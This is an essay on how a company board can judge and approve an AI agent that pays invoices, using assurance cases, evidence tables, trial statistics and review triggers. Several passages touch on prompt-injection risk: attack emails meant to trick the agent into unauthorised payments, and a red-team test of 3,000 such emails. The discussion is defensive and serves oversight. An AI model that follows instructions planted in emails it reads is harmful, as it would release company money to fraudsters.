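| "We blocked 9,000 attacks last quarter" | Nobody counted the attacks that succeeded unnoticed | How long did our last simulated fraud go undetected? |

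These figures have proper uses. For example, a maturity score can show whether a security department is improving from year to year. But the figures become misleading when a board uses them to approve a particular system. Targets make this worse, because a team that has to close 95 per cent of its findings will be tempted to leave the hardest ones until last.

### The assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the argument for believing it, the evidence behind the argument and the doubts that remain. Suppose managers claim that the invoice agent cannot release more than $5,000 a day by itself. They argue that every payment passes through a payment system that keeps a running total, and that the agent cannot raise the limit. The evidence is the list of the agent's credentials and the reviewer's test, in which the system refused a payment that would have taken the total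 over the limit. The remaining doubt is that the company may have missed a credential, as it did with the vendor's forgotten service account.

Security reports often don't explain how their evidence supports their conclusions. For example, a SOC 2 report does not show that an agent resists malicious emails, and a vendor would soon discover this if it had to write down its reasoning.

The method comes from safety engineering. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit a "safety case" for each installation. But a safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe.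 A board can reduce this danger by asking someone outside the project to look for reasons each claim might be false.

### A one-page paper for the invoice agent

Managers could open their paper to the board like this:

"We ask the board to let the invoice agent pay up to $5,000 a day without approval until 30 June 2027. We expect payment fraud to cost about $18,000 a year. If all 20 attacks we expect in a year succeeded, we could lose $300,000 through automatic payments. Insurance would not cover these losses, because each is below our retention. The agent currently breaks the board's rule on contracts. Before the board's approval takes effect, we will restrict the agent to sending fixed messages to addresses already on record."

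The rest of the page would contain the assurance case in short form:

| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone cannot release more than $5,000 a day | Permission check: the payment system refused payments above the limit | Another forgotten credential might bypass the limit |
| Someone notices a false payment within three days | **No evidence** | A drill with simulated frauds has yet to take place |
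| New bank details take effect only after a person confirms them | Penetration test: the service account that could change them no longer works | Employees may skip the phone call when busy |
| Employees reject false payments above the limit | **No evidence from this company** | Volunteers in an experiment approved about a quarter of unsafe requests, even with the best screen |
| Few attack emails cause an unauthorised payment | Attack test: none of 3,000 emails from 120 templates succeeded, giving an upper bound of 2.5 per cent | Attackers may use new methods |
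| Contracts leave only when a person sends them | Architecture finding: **the claim is false today** | Someone must test the restriction on messages |
| The vendor approves software changes before release | Document: SOC 2 report for the year to June 2026, with one exception | The report may not cover the agent, and is five months old |

A non-technical director can see from this page that the second claim needs attention. The $15,000 maximum loss depends on detecting fraud within three days, which nobody has tested. If detection took 30 days, one fraud could cost $150,000, more than seven times what the board allows. The company could test its detection time with a drill within weeks, at little cost.

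The page also shows how much depends on the attack test. If there are 20 attacks a year and employees approve a quarter of the false $120,000 payments, expected losses would exceed the board's $50,000 limit if more than about 5.6 per cent of attacks succeeded. The test's upper bound of 2.5 per cent leaves some margin, provided criminals use attacks similar to those tested. The employees' approval rate is less certain because it comes from volunteers doing other tasks.

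Directors cannot check every row themselves, but they can pick one at each meeting and ask to see the log or test record behind it, without telling managers in advance which one.

### Four possible decisions

The board can approve the agent as proposed, approve it with limits, order a trial or refuse. Approval as proposed suits an agent whose worst plausible loss is small and reversible, such as one that drafts internal summaries from public material. It would be hard to defend for the invoice agent, which sends money the company often cannot recover.

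Limits are worth imposing when software can enforce them and the agent remains useful. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until security practices mature. This supports approving the invoice agent with the daily limit and the restriction on messages, if the fraud drill succeeds. Until then, the organisation could have an employee release each payment.

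A trial helps when ordinary use will answer the board's question. In three months, the invoice agent would receive about 10,000 messages. If it mishandled one in a thousand, the company could expect about ten errors, enough to notice the problem and estimate its cost. But only about five of the messages would be fraud attempts. If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, there is a 90 per cent chance that none will succeed during the trial. Even if each has a 10 per cent chance, the probability that none will succeed is 59 per cent. A trial without a successful fraud is therefore weak evidence that the agent is secure. The board should set the end date and the conditions for stopping in advance, because people who have come to rely on an agent will find reasons to keep it.

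Refusing the agent makes sense if nothing effectively limits a severe loss, or if something simpler would do the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes. For the invoice company, an ordinary program that matches invoices with purchase orders might be enough. The board should compare the agent with what the company would otherwise use, because clerks also pay false invoices.

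If the board approves the agent, it should name an owner and set a date when the approval expires. It should also ask whether someone can switch the agent off immediately, and how the company would pay its suppliers the next day without it.

### When to reopen the assessment

In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation checked its agent's permissions only at launch and missed the risks that built up later. The board can prevent this by listing the events that end its approval or require a new check:

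- **A new tool.** If the invoice agent gains the ability to issue refunds, the assessor has to redo the permission table and trace the new paths from outsiders' emails to refunds.
- **Wider permissions.** Raising the daily limit to $50,000 would raise the maximum loss from a three-day fraud to $150,000. This breaks the board's first rule, so managers should not be able to make the change alone.
- **A changed model.** The attack test no longer describes the agent, and testers should repeat it with some new attacks. The check of the payment limit still holds, because the limit does not depend on the model.
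- **A new source of outside content.** If the agent starts reading suppliers' websites as well as emails, strangers can reach it by a route that nobody has reviewed.
- **An incident.** This includes near misses, and incidents at the vendor or the model provider.

An assurance case reduces the work in these reviews because each event affects only some of the claims. Model updates can arrive every few months, and a full assessment each time would be impractical. Managers can handle most reviews and return to the board only when a result suggests that one of the board's rules may be broken. The expiry date prompts a review even when changes are too gradual to trigger anything on the list.

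The company also needs to hear about changes it did not make. Its contract should require the vendor to announce a new model before switching to it. The British bill would require managed service providers and some other technology suppliers to notify customers likely to have been harmed by an incident. Business Quarter notes that genuine warnings can resemble fraudulent ones, since both may ask people to change passwords. The company should therefore agree in advance with its vendor on a channel for these notices, other than the mailbox the agent reads.

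### Whether directors know enough

The Conference Board's figures suggest that most boards could not judge for themselves whether a model resists prompt injection. If so, asking them to approve agents may only formalize a decision specialists have already made.

Directors regularly decide on lawsuits and pension liabilities without being lawyers or actuaries. They can ask whether a claim has evidence, how old the evidence is and who produced it. The most important gap in the invoice agent's case was that nobody had tested the three-day detection time, and directors could have found it by asking these questions.

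Directors find weak evidence hard to recognise. A test in which 3,000 attacks failed would probably impress a director, who might not think to ask how many of the attacks were variations on the same trick. The board therefore needs an adviser, such as an internal auditor or an outside specialist, who understands such tests and does not report to the managers proposing the agent. Respondents to a Deloitte survey said their organisations more commonly improve their grasp of AI through management briefings and director education than through formal governance. Briefings are useful, but they often come from the people whose claims the board is supposed to check.

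Recruiting a director with AI expertise can also help. In a Conference Board survey, 21 per cent of executives said their companies planned to add directors with AI or technology expertise. But the other directors might then leave every question about AI to that person, who may know a lot about models and little about payment fraud.

### Whether review slows useful adoption

The opposite complaint is that boards will delay useful agents over small risks. Suppose the invoice agent saves the company $10,000 a month. A three-month review would cost $30,000 in lost savings, more than the $18,000 the company expects to lose to fraud in a year. A board that insisted on reviewing every agent this way would often do more harm than good.

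An executive quoted in Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* argues that directors who treat AI as a standing strategic priority create the conditions for better governance and lasting value. This is an opinion, not a measured result, and the executive works for BoardProspects, which published the research with Protiviti. A board can also discuss AI strategy without examining the evidence about a particular agent.

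It is better for the board to review only the agents that exceed its rules. If the company has fifty agents and four exceed them, managers can approve the other 46. An enforced limit can also save time, because the company can let an agent release up to $5,000 a day while testers continue their work. The cost of delay then depends on how much of the work the agent can do within the limit. If most invoices are for more than $5,000, employees will still release most of the money, and the company will get few of the savings until it has better evidence or adopts the redesign.
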